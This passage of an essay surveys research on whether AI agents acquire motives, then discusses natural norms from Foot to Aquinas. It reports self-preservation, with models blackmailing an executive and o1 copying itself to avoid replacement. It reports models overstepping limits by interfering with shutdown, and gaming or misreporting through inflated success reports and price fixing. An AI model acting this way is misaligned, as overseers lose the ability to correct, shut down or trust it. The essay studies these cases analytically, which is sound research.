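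Despite all this, Boudry supports the three's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. What remains in dispute is mainly how soon such agents could escape control and evolve, and the breeder and ecosystem labels do not settle that by themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a way of measuring when a system has moved from one to the other. They would have assessors check for five things:

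- the ability to start new copies or instances of itself;
- memories, instructions or code that the copies inherit;
- ways for those inherited parts to change;
- pressures that favour some versions over others;
- access to tools such as browsers and cloud servers.

The stock agent that rents its own computing already has the last of these. Suppose it can also start a second agent to handle a busy week and give it a copy of its saved notes. If each agent can edit its notes, and the hospitals renew the budgets only of agents that keep the shelves full, all five are present. This can happen without anyone releasing a virus or losing control of a laboratory. The hospitals could still stop the process by requiring approval before an agent starts copies or rents servers. Rana and Singh recommend such limits, along with records of which version each system came from.

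### What a market rewards

Heylighen expects selection for usefulness to keep AI submissive, but customers can select only for the usefulness they perceive. Suppose one version of the stock agent fills 95% of the wards' requests and reports 95%. Another fills 92%, records some of the missed requests as withdrawn, and reports 98%. The second version spreads if managers renew contracts based on these reports, but the first spreads if they send someone to count what reached the wards.

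Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a more general result. He models AIs that design their successors rather than changing by random mutation. If fooling human evaluators increases an AI's reproductive success beyond what its real ability earns, selection favours both ability and deception. So customers who saw their agents improve could not conclude that the agents were also honest. Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria instead of human judgement. That would help with the false reports, but an objective count of the wards' supplies would still favour the hoarder, because it leaves out the other hospital.

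*Evolving Deception* (2026) looks for the same pressure in language models. Agents compete in a simulated bidding arena and revise their strategies over repeated rounds, and the competition leads them to favour deceptive strategies. How far this carries over to real markets depends on whether buyers can check what they bought and remember who cheated them. A hospital might notice the missing supplies within days, but a flaw in an agent's long-term advice could take years to appear.

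Markets can also favour persistence in systems that have no motive to survive. A version of the stock agent might happen to keep its records in a format that no other program reads well. Because hospitals find it expensive to replace, it stays in service longer, and the company bases its next version on whatever is still in service. This agent does nothing to stop engineers from switching it off. But some copies might respond to news of a replacement by sending managers a list of everything that could go wrong. If those copies last longer and the company keeps building on them, selection will have favoured something much closer to a motive to stay in service.

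Selection can also work in people's favour, but only under certain conditions. Samuel Butler hoped that machines would treat us well because they would need us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test that hope in a mathematical model and find that dependence alone is not enough. If one AI lineage helps people become richer and more numerous, every lineage may benefit from their support, including those that did nothing to help. The helpful lineage then loses ground because it alone bears the burden of helping.

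A failure that hits many copies at once, such as a fault in software they share, can let a helpful lineage outgrow a selfish one if people restore more of the helpful copies. Suppose the selfish lineage grows by 10% in an ordinary round and the helpful one by 5%, because helping uses up resources. Every twentieth round, all the copies fail, and people restore 90% of the helpful ones but only 30% of the selfish ones. Over the 20 rounds, the helpful lineage multiplies by 1.05¹⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 2.27 and the selfish one by 1.10¹⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 1.83, so the helpful lineage outgrows the selfish one. If people could not tell them apart and restored 60% of each, the figures would be 1.52 and 3.67. The selfish lineage would also reach 3.67 if it learned to restore 60% of its copies by itself.

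Lo and Zhao find the same two weak points in their own model, in which a lineage usually does best by mixing helpful and selfish behaviour. People have to recognize the AI that helped them, and AI has to keep needing people. Both conditions can fail as AI becomes more autonomous or as people tire of checking, since those who do not check also benefit.

Harsher control does not necessarily solve the problem. Lo and Zhao find that when people evaluate AI imperfectly, strong penalties can let a system gain more by appearing compliant or evading control than by complying. Good behaviour established through control can also fade once the restrictions end. If the company discards 10% of its hoarding agents in each of 50 rounds, only about six copies in 10,000 will still be hoarders. But the hospitals still prefer full shelves, so if the company then stops testing, the remaining hoarders regain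 their 5% advantage and make up half the population just over 150 rounds later.

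## What motives present AI systems show, and where they may come from

Language models could acquire human-like motives without evolving, because people, who did evolve, wrote most of their training text. When developers train a model to act as a helpful assistant, it can draw on what it has learned from that text about how people behave. Čapek's robot Radius similarly learned about domination in Helena's library.

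### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this route in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They write for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and credit the basic idea to earlier authors. They argue that in the first stage of training, a model learns to simulate a huge number of characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional people and the robots of science fiction. In one of their examples, a model continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent David's ambition, but it did not have to be ambitious itself.

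The second stage refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think we can predict much of what a chatbot will do from this character's traits, just as we can predict the lukewarm reference from what we know about David.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The model began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming, though nobody had rewarded it for that. A person who slips security flaws into a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious person. When researchers changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the side effect disappeared, even though the model was learning to write the same code. Marks and colleagues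 compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be one.

In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made a badly trained version behave better. Assistants also behaved worse when the first stage of their training included more descriptions of badly behaved AI, and better when it included more descriptions of well-behaved AI.

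Some of the traits that AI systems borrow from human writing are comic. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Researchers also started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with some words about concealing a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of the model's later training rewarded a desire for paperclips, and they think the goal came from stories about dangerous AI.

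A model that did not evolve to be vengeful could still have learned how mistreated people behave, and could portray the Assistant as one of them. This possibility weakens the argument in *If Anyone Builds It* that AIs will not resent unpaid work. Because of it, Marks and colleagues recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

### Whether anything lies behind the character

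The persona account would be reassuring if the Assistant were the only source of goal-directed behaviour, because developers would only have to get one fairly human character right. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it is the only source. In one popular picture, the underlying model is a shoggoth, a tentacled alien from horror fiction, that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the opposite picture, the model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no goals itself.

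They also describe an intermediate possibility. If a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, the model might learn to try different personas on each user and stay with whichever one holds that user's attention. The whole system would then have a motive to get attention, even if none of the personas cared about it.

An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how hard it is to separate the Assistant character from the model. Researchers gave the model an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would solve a probability problem, and if tails, it would help with a mass poisoning. The model had to write the user's next word, so the Assistant was not supposed to be speaking. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the same model before its second stage of training gave each result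 a probability of about 50%. So training had given the model a preference that also affected the words it wrote for the user. This is some evidence against the view that the model only plays characters and has no preferences of its own, but it falls far short of showing that the character hides a mind with alien motives.

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from a random start, with no human games to copy. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that a much longer second stage of training could make the persona account less accurate, though they had not noticed this in 2025, when developers expanded that stage considerably.

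### Preferences without a body

Heylighen agrees that models absorb human values from text and from people's ratings, but he counts these as *acquired preferences*, not as *inherent values* like those of living things. An acquired preference only operates when an input activates it. If a user's message leads a chatbot to write that it feels anxious, its parameters don't change, and the next user gets the same model. Deleting the conversation removes any trace of the anxiety. A person who has had a bad fright may still be tense and sleepless that night.

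This difference is real, but it concerns moods more than preferences. Whatever training has put into the parameters is present in every conversation, so deleting one does not remove it. An agent may also have memory outside its parameters. If the hospitals' stock agent writes "they plan to replace me on Monday" in its saved notes, it will find the sentence there the next time it runs.

Boudry compares a chatbot's apparent deception to its declarations of undying love, which only appear to express romantic feeling. He may well be right that the chatbot feels no love, but a motive can affect what an agent does even if the agent doesn't feel it. A model that imitates a lover's words might go on to imitate a lover's jealousy.

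### What models choose when someone asks

If training gives models motives, their choices should be somewhat consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 language models with 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order, in case the model simply favoured the first option.

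To find out whether one ranking could explain a model's choices, they gave each outcome a score that varies around an average μ with variance σ². The predicted probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average scores of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. If no set of scores predicts the choices well, the model has no consistent ranking.

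Larger models fitted the formula better. Their preferences were also rarely circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices were circular in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest score for that model more than 60% of the time.

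Several of the rankings bear on the motives that people fear:

- Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without force. Larger models were generally strongly against power gained by force, though some capable ones were not.
- Models moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves would spread.
- Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed.
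- GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The third result resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show models resisting change. Their study relied mainly on stated preferences. A model that had to pick a letter could not reply that it did not care much either way, and its choice had no consequences.

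They also report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A rate this striking can come from a weak preference if the model's choices depend little on the number of lives. To calculate such rates, they assume that the value of *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*, and fit *a* and *b* to the model's choices. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*. Suppose Δ*b* is 0.23 and *a* is 0.1 (these are invented values, not GPT-4o's). The rate is then e^2.3, or about ten to one. But if the scores have the same variances as in the example above, the model picks the favoured country only 59% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

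### Preferences that do not make a model try harder

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate anything. Using seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, they first repeated the ranking exercise with religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The rankings were again consistent, and on average they correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

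Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. It was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without being told which was which.

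The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the preference had no detectable effect. The models could do better work, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort. The prize's purpose also affected the entries. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, they won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for a competition that had no sponsor.

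Newer models also rank outcomes consistently, but a ranking is poor evidence of a motive that affects behaviour outside the questionnaire. Still, the experiment does not show that preferences never affect behaviour. A solicitor may care which charity inherits a house and still draft every will equally well. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. Also, none of the outcomes offered in the writing competition concerned the model's own survival.

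### Models that learn of their replacement

Other experiments give a model a chance to influence its own future. In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models acted as agents at a simulated company. The agent discovered that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options. The experiment therefore shows what models may do when their options are restricted this way, but not how often such situations will occur.

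To test whether the agents resisted replacement only to finish their assigned work, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system had the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote in their reasoning that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others questioned whether the replacement really shared their priorities. A few wrote that self-preservation was critical, or made up an ethical rule that allowed it. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes.

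We can't rule out an instrumental goal, given the doubts about the replacement. An agent that cares about the company has a reason to stay if it thinks its successor will do the job badly. But the scenario also resembles the plot of a thriller, with a guilty secret, a deadline and a victim who holds the evidence. A model trained on many thrillers could continue the story the way they usually go.

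Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, ran a similar test on OpenAI's o1 and published the result in December 2024. Researchers gave the model a strong goal and let it find internal messages saying that it was not performing as intended and would soon be replaced. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, the model tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of runs. This behaviour was not typical, but it would matter in a system that people run millions of times.

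Models can also misbehave when they face no threat, such as being replaced. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business. Its instructions were to maximize profit, which gave it a reason to cheat, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied to suppliers in negotiations.

### The shutdown tests

In the largest set of experiments on shutdown, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a warning that its machine would shut down when it asked for the next problem. It could let this happen and leave the work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. *Existential Indifference* (2026) puts the total at more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interfered to finish the task. The highest rate of interference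 was 97%, despite instructions not to interfere.

One extreme result is weak evidence about models in general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets aside one of the 13 models and argues that most of the results for the other 12 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also notes that finishing a maths quiz harms no one, and that the models had no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt their work.

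Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning, so looking around the computer first was a failure.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| That a shutdown might come and it should allow it | 84% |
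| That allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, never resisted shutdown in 500 runs under the clearest instructions. The DeepMind researchers concluded that Gemini was trying to follow conflicting instructions whose order of priority was unclear to it. Its written reasoning supports this. In a third of its failures without an advance warning, the reasoning raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but 89% of them included this reasoning.

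A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, checked both findings on o4-mini. With Palisade's instructions, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade reported. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

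"Confusion" does not fully describe all of this, however. The instructions in the BlueDot test were to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which a person would find clear enough. The DeepMind wording mainly added that shutdown took priority over everything else. So some of the models may have understood the instructions but given them too little weight. Palisade also tried clearer instructions of its own, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

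The models may have had a motive to carry on even though they obeyed the clearest instructions, just as a dog that drops a sausage on command still wanted it. But their obedience does show that any such motive was weaker than their motive to follow a clear instruction, even when they had read that they were about to be wiped. One of Palisade's researchers agrees that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task and not from a general wish to survive.

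Newer studies test how agents respond to shutdown requests during ordinary jobs. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts these requests into software engineering tasks and has tested seven models. Some of the requests are forgeries that the agent should ignore. This is a sensible addition, because if the stock agent stopped work whenever it received an email asking it to, anyone who could write to it could make the hospitals run out of supplies. But the method only tests how an agent responds once a request has arrived, not whether it would try to stop people from sending one.

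The rates from the earlier experiments are for particular models, most of which developers have since replaced, so they can't be assumed to hold for the systems in use in late 2026. The finding that small changes in wording can change the results a lot is more likely to carry over.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

There are at least four possible explanations for why a model resists shutdown or replacement, and they lead to different predictions. It may be trying to stay on because that helps it reach a goal, as Omohundro and Russell predicted. It may be imitating how people, or the AIs in stories, behave under threat. It may be following a habit that training rewarded, such as continuing until a task is complete. Or it may be confused about what its operators want.

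| Explanation | Resistance should disappear when | Resistance should continue when |
|---|---|---|
| Means to a goal | the task is done, or the agent believes another system will do it | staying on helps, however dull the setting |
| Imitation of human text | nothing in the setting suggests a threatened character | the story calls for it, even if the agent gains nothing |
| Habit rewarded in training | the situation stops resembling training tasks | a task is unfinished, even if finishing it has become pointless |
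| Confusion about instructions | the operators say clearly what comes first | instructions still conflict |

In the maths test, confusion or a habit of finishing tasks explains most of what happened. Resistance vanished when the instructions set a clear order of priority, and also when the work was already done. A model that was imitating a creature in fear of death should have resisted more when it learned that it would be wiped, but none did. An instrumental goal also fits, provided that obeying a clear instruction mattered more to the model than finishing the quiz. (A list of sums is not much of a story, so the test gives imitation little to work with.)

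The blackmail experiment points more towards imitation. Models still resisted being replaced when they had no assigned goal and their successor was like-minded, and some gave reasons that a threatened employee might give. A habit of completing tasks explains little here because the models had no particular task to complete. Confusion may explain some of the resistance, but telling the models not to blackmail anyone did not reliably stop them, whereas a clear order of priority was enough to stop the resistance in the maths test.

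The insecure-code experiments most clearly distinguish imitation from habit. Two models learned to produce the same code, so they should have turned out the same if only the rewarded output mattered. They turned out differently because the requests for that code implied different kinds of character.

The clearest case so far outside the laboratory is better explained by habit or an instrumental goal than by a wish to survive. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test they were taking would be scored.

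Behaviour in simulated worlds is harder to interpret. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents into a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic computer model in which simple agents must gather sugar to stay alive. Unlike a maths quiz, this makes survival a practical concern for the agents. But a model would look for food in such a world whether it had an instrumental reason to eat or was acting out a story about starvation. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could give some agents a task that their death would complete. An agent that valued survival only as a means should then let itself starve.

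*Existential Indifference* describes another approach, a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that looks for a bias towards self-preservation by reversing the model's role. Suppose the hospitals ask the stock agent twice whether to switch to a better system, telling it first that it is the system in use and then that it is the newcomer. The evidence about the two systems is the same both times. If the agent recommends keeping the current system in the first case and switching in the second, its advice depends on its own position and not on what is good for the wards. This is better evidence than asking the agent whether it minds being replaced, since a model can learn the approved answer to that question. But it still does not explain the bias, because people favour themselves too, and the model could have learned to do the same from their writing.

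The explanations can also be true together. A model may learn from stories that a threatened agent fights back, and then be rewarded in training because fighting back helped it finish a task. Its motive would then come from both the stories and the reward, and choosing one as the source would be rather artificial.

### Why behaviour alone does not establish a final goal

Suppose the engineers do everything they can to remove the stock agent's reasons for staying on. They place the weekend's orders, start the replacement early and tell the agent that shutdown takes priority over every other instruction, but on Friday evening it is still running. It looks as if the agent wants to survive for its own sake, but it may believe that the replacement is faulty or suspect that the email is a forgery. It may be playing a loyal employee who refuses to abandon the patients. Or its training may have rewarded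 persistence so often that it persists here without any further aim.

The engineers could test each possibility by showing the agent that the replacement works, confirming the order in person, and giving it a different role. Each test would rule out some explanations, but only for the circumstances they tried. A claim about a final goal covers every circumstance, including untested ones, and more than one goal could produce any finite record of behaviour.

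Good behaviour is no easier to interpret, partly because an agent that shuts down on request may have noticed that it was being tested. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and a model could consider this without writing it down.

Looking inside a model can help. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict a model's preferences between outcomes from its internal activity, and that this worked better in larger models. This shows that the model contains something like a ranking of outcomes, but not that the ranking drives its behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition gives reason to doubt that it does. The work on persona patterns goes further because when researchers changed a pattern, the behaviour changed too. If engineers found a pattern that made the stock agent try to keep its job when they strengthened it and give the job up when they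 weakened it, and this happened in storerooms, maths quizzes and thrillers alike, they would have good evidence of a general motive to stay on. They would still have to find out whether the agent wanted to stay on as an end in itself or as a means to something else it wanted in all those settings.

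## What a natural norm is, and which kinds could apply to a machine

A norm is a standard by which a thing can go well or badly, or an act can be right or wrong. Even if the engineers established that the stock agent wants to stay on for its own sake, they would not know whether anything had gone wrong with it. Wanting to live is healthy in a wolf, but a lift that wanted to keep running would be faulty. The engineers would need a norm to tell which of the two the agent resembles.

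A natural norm is supposed to follow from what a thing is rather than from anyone's decision, but the phrase covers at least six different ideas, only some of which apply to an AI. An agent is *bound* by a norm if the norm is a correct standard for judging it, whether or not the agent is motivated to comply. So we can't infer what an agent will do from the fact that a norm applies to it.

### Laws and averages

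The laws of nature apply to everything, including AI. No signal between two servers travels faster than light, and every processor gives off heat. But these laws describe what happens, and nothing can break them. When nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus straying from the path they had calculated, they assumed that their calculation was missing something, not that the planet had broken a law. They looked for an unknown body pulling on it and found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, but no such body turned up, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Laws of nature are not norms, because a standard that nothing can fail to meet cannot separate good from bad.

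An individual can differ from most of its species without being defective. Most people are right-handed, but there is nothing wrong with a left-handed person. A common condition can also be bad, as tooth decay is. A language model belongs to no species, but we can compare it with other language models, and by that comparison flattery is quite normal. We can therefore predict that the next chatbot will probably flatter its users too, provided its developers train it in much the same way, but we can't infer whether it should from how common flattery is.

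### What a part is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only a failure to pump would worry us. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright explained such differences in terms of history. Roughly, a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the thump is a by-product.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed this idea into a theory of *proper functions*. She gives two ways an item can have one, in a passage quoted in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (Millum 2006). First, it may be a copy of earlier items that did a certain job, and exist partly because they did it. Sparrows have mottled brown feathers because such feathers hid their ancestors from predators. Second, it may be the product of something else that has a job and normally does it by making such items. A sparrow's nest has the function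 of protecting chicks because the building behaviour that produces it has that function.

You can't reliably predict what a thing will do from its function. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, though that is their function. A function also doesn't have to be good for its owner. The function of a worker honeybee's sting is to defend the colony, but when the bee stings a mammal, the barbed sting usually stays in the skin and the bee dies.

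### What an organism needs

Things went badly for the bee by a standard that comes from its own need to stay alive. The French physician and philosopher Georges Canguilhem argued in *The Normal and the Pathological* that health differs from being average. A living thing is never indifferent to its conditions. When they change, a healthy one can settle into a new way of working, while a sick one copes only within narrow limits, like a man with a weak heart who feels fine as long as he avoids stairs.

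Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, traced this need to metabolism, much as Heylighen traces values to autopoiesis, or self-production. Unlike a stone, an organism lasts only by replacing its material. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on the theory of life and mind, pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone gives a pass-or-fail standard, because an organism either keeps producing itself or stops. This standard cannot explain why a hungry animal is worse off than a well-fed one while both are alive. Di Paolo added *adaptivity*, an organism's ability to detect that it is moving towards the limits of survival and act before reaching them. Heylighen's bacterium, which changes direction when food gets scarcer, has this ability.

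This norm predicts behaviour better than a function does, because organisms that ignore their own needs rarely survive long. No present AI produces its own parts. The version of the stock agent that renews its server contracts before they lapse has something like adaptivity, but it keeps itself running for the sake of the wards. Jonas criticized the early theorists of self-steering machines for attributing purposes to devices that had no needs of their own, and he would presumably have objected to attributing purposes to this agent too.

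But nothing in the idea of a natural norm limits it to cells. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* describes hypothetical robots in the asteroid belt that build workers from local materials, and queens that found new colonies. Such robots could thrive or fail to thrive, much as an ant colony can.

### The wolf that eats without hunting

The English philosopher Philippa Foot came to natural norms through ethics. She heard about the concentration camps as she returned to Oxford in 1945, when several leading philosophers held that moral judgements merely express attitudes. In an interview in Voorhoeve's *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), she says she thought this had to be wrong, because it meant nobody could tell a Nazi, with any substance, "we are right, and you are wrong". Her final answer, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), begins with plants and animals.

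Foot took up an observation by her former student Michael Thompson about the sentence "Humans have 32 teeth". The sentence describes human beings as a kind. It doesn't mean that all or even most humans have 32 teeth, since very few have the full set, but it means more than that some do. Thompson calls such sentences *natural-historical judgements*, and they are common in nature documentaries. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, gives the example "The bobcat has four legs". If most bobcats lost a leg in accidents, the sentence would still be true, and most bobcats would have a defect.

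In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson argues that we rely on such judgements even to describe what an organism is doing. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium, but growth or self-maintenance in a condor, so we can't tell which process is occurring unless we know what kind of creature it is occurring in. Thompson calls this kind a *life form*, and it supplies the standard for judging each of its members.

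Foot added that only some true descriptions of a kind can show that an individual is defective. A peacock needs a colourful tail to get a mate, so a drab tail is a defect. As far as she knew, the patch of blue on a blue tit does nothing for the bird, so a blue tit without one would merely be odd. A feature is judged by the part it plays in the life of the species, not by how it works out on one occasion. Levy (2009) explains that a slow deer is defective even if a swift one happens to run into a trap.

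Foot's best-known example is a wolf that eats from the kill without joining the hunt:

1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. That is how wolves get their food, so taking part in the hunt has a role in their lives.
3. This wolf eats but does not take part.
4. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

None of these steps refers to what people want from wolves. The wolf does not have to suffer for its laziness either, and may be the best-fed animal in the pack. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, a sympathetic reading of the theory, argues that what is good for a living thing is inseparable from its being good as a member of its kind. On that view, the lazy wolf would not be doing well, however well it ate.

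The standard can change when a species' way of life changes. Foot accepts that foxes need less speed now that many of them find food in towns. But she doesn't think the standard changes with every change of surroundings. A predator's lack of fierceness may be useful to a zoo, but she thinks it may still be a defect.

### From wolves to promises

Oaks need deep roots and owls need good night vision. Foot thinks people need virtues in the same sense. An animal that liked alcohol and had plenty of it would probably drink itself to death, she says, but a person can understand what alcohol does and hold back. So people need temperance as deer need speed. She asks Voorhoeve where, in moving from deer to people, she has switched to a different kind of judgement.

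Much of human life depends on people being able to bind one another through promises, so someone who breaks his promises whenever it suits him also has a defect. The defect is in his will, which for Foot means his capacity to recognize reasons and act on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she thought this capacity made a "sea change" in how we evaluate our own species. Animals pursue good things that they see, but human beings "go for what they see as good".

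So Foot does not measure a human life by survival or the number of children. She counts being unable to have children as a defect, but not choosing not to have any. She also discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland whom the Nazis condemned to death for refusing to join the SS. She thinks he chose well, even though he died as a result.

Millum accepts that we judge organisms by their functions, but he thinks we can learn what those functions are only from evolutionary history. Biologists can try to find out whether selection favoured a stag's antlers for fighting off predators or for fighting other stags, whereas Foot and Thompson offer no serious method for settling the question. But if human functions are evolved functions, Foot's ethics has a problem, because evolution is unlikely to have made people as virtuous as possible.

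Foot's defenders reply that natural-historical judgements describe how a kind of creature lives, not how it came to live that way. This lets the theory avoid Millum's conclusion, but makes it harder to explain how anyone could discover that justice belongs in the description of human life and cheating does not, since people do both. Thompson answers that we know this from the inside, as beings who already treat justice as a reason, and that our confidence in it must at some level be groundless. That may be true, but it is little help to anyone who hoped that facts about nature would support justice.

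The philosopher John McDowell doubts that a natural norm can give a reasoning creature a reason to comply. He imagines a wolf that acquires reason and wonders why it should help with the hunt when it could do nothing and still take a share (discussed in Deligiorgi 2019, *Moral Natural Norms*). If we told the wolf that wolves need to cooperate, it might agree and still ask what that has to do with its own choice. For some years Foot herself took a similar view of people. In 1972 she wrote that someone who saw no reason to be moral could be convicted "of villainy but not of inconsistency".

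Foot later rejected the assumption that all our reasons depend on what we want. Her example is a young smoker who doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. She thinks he is being silly, whatever he wants now. If prudence can give him a reason he doesn't care about, she asks, why can't justice? Voorhoeve answers that prudence at least concerns the smoker's own future projects, while justice may have no connection with anything he will ever want. This seems fair, but Foot's critics must still explain why future wants should count when present ones don't. The dispute makes little difference to predicting behavior, because the wolf may go on idling even if it has a reason to hunt.

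Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, asks how Foot's theory decides who belongs to the human kind. One of his cases is Francis Dolarhyde, a murderer in a Thomas Harris novel who believes that he has become something greater than a man. Dolarhyde is biologically human, but Foot's defenders often say that biology does not ultimately settle how we should understand a life form. If it did, the first meerkat to give alarm calls would have been defective, though its descendants depend on such calls. But if our own interpretation settles the matter instead, it is unclear what prevents Dolarhyde from interpreting himself as something other than human. Woodcock expects defenders to answer that the facts about our species are not open to arbitrary interpretation. That answer is sensible, but it restores some of the authority they had denied to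 biology.

A follower of Immanuel Kant can avoid the problem by saying that moral norms bind anyone who can reason, whatever their species. Foot cannot say this without giving up the idea that human nature matters. Thompson accepts the consequence that some moral norms may not bind every species that can reason. He thinks there might be a species whose members reason only about how to get what they want, or only about that and their own long-term interests. A member of such a species would not be defective for ignoring considerations of justice.

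On Foot's account, present AI systems have no natural goodness or defect, because only living things do. A machine that was alive and could reason would, on her account, be good or defective by the standards of its own life form. Those standards might overlap with ours if the machine lived in a similar way, but they would not necessarily include keeping promises to people.

### Aquinas and the law for rational creatures

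The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas used "natural law" in another sense, to mean rational creatures' share in the eternal law by which God governs all of creation. Stones and wolves follow the eternal law without understanding it, but rational creatures share in it by grasping what is good and directing themselves towards it. The first precept of natural law is to do and pursue good and avoid evil. Aquinas derives more specific precepts from human inclinations, including those to stay alive, raise children, live in society and know the truth about God.

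People often break this law, so being under it does not predict that anyone will obey. It could apply to a machine only if the machine were a rational creature in Aquinas's sense. He thought understanding was not the work of any bodily organ, so most of his followers would probably deny that a computer could understand. The New Atlantis asks whether natural law would apply if AI crossed from artifice to a kind of nature. It quotes Aquinas's comparison of nature to a shipbuilder's art placed inside the timbers so that they could form themselves into a ship, which suggests what such a crossing would involve. A machine that shaped itself in this way would be less like an ordinary artefact, but it would still need to understand good and evil before Aquinas's natural law could bind it.

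### Clocks, programs and trained models

Artefacts have norms too. A clock that loses an hour a day is a bad clock, and a payroll program that pays everyone twice is malfunctioning. According to The New Atlantis, people impose functions on screwdrivers and self-driving cars for their own ends. Because these norms come from makers and users, people can change them. If someone hangs up a stopped clock because they like its case, it isn't defective as an ornament. Natural norms don't depend on people's purposes in this way, so a zookeeper who would prefer a tame wolf cannot make tameness a good quality in wolves.

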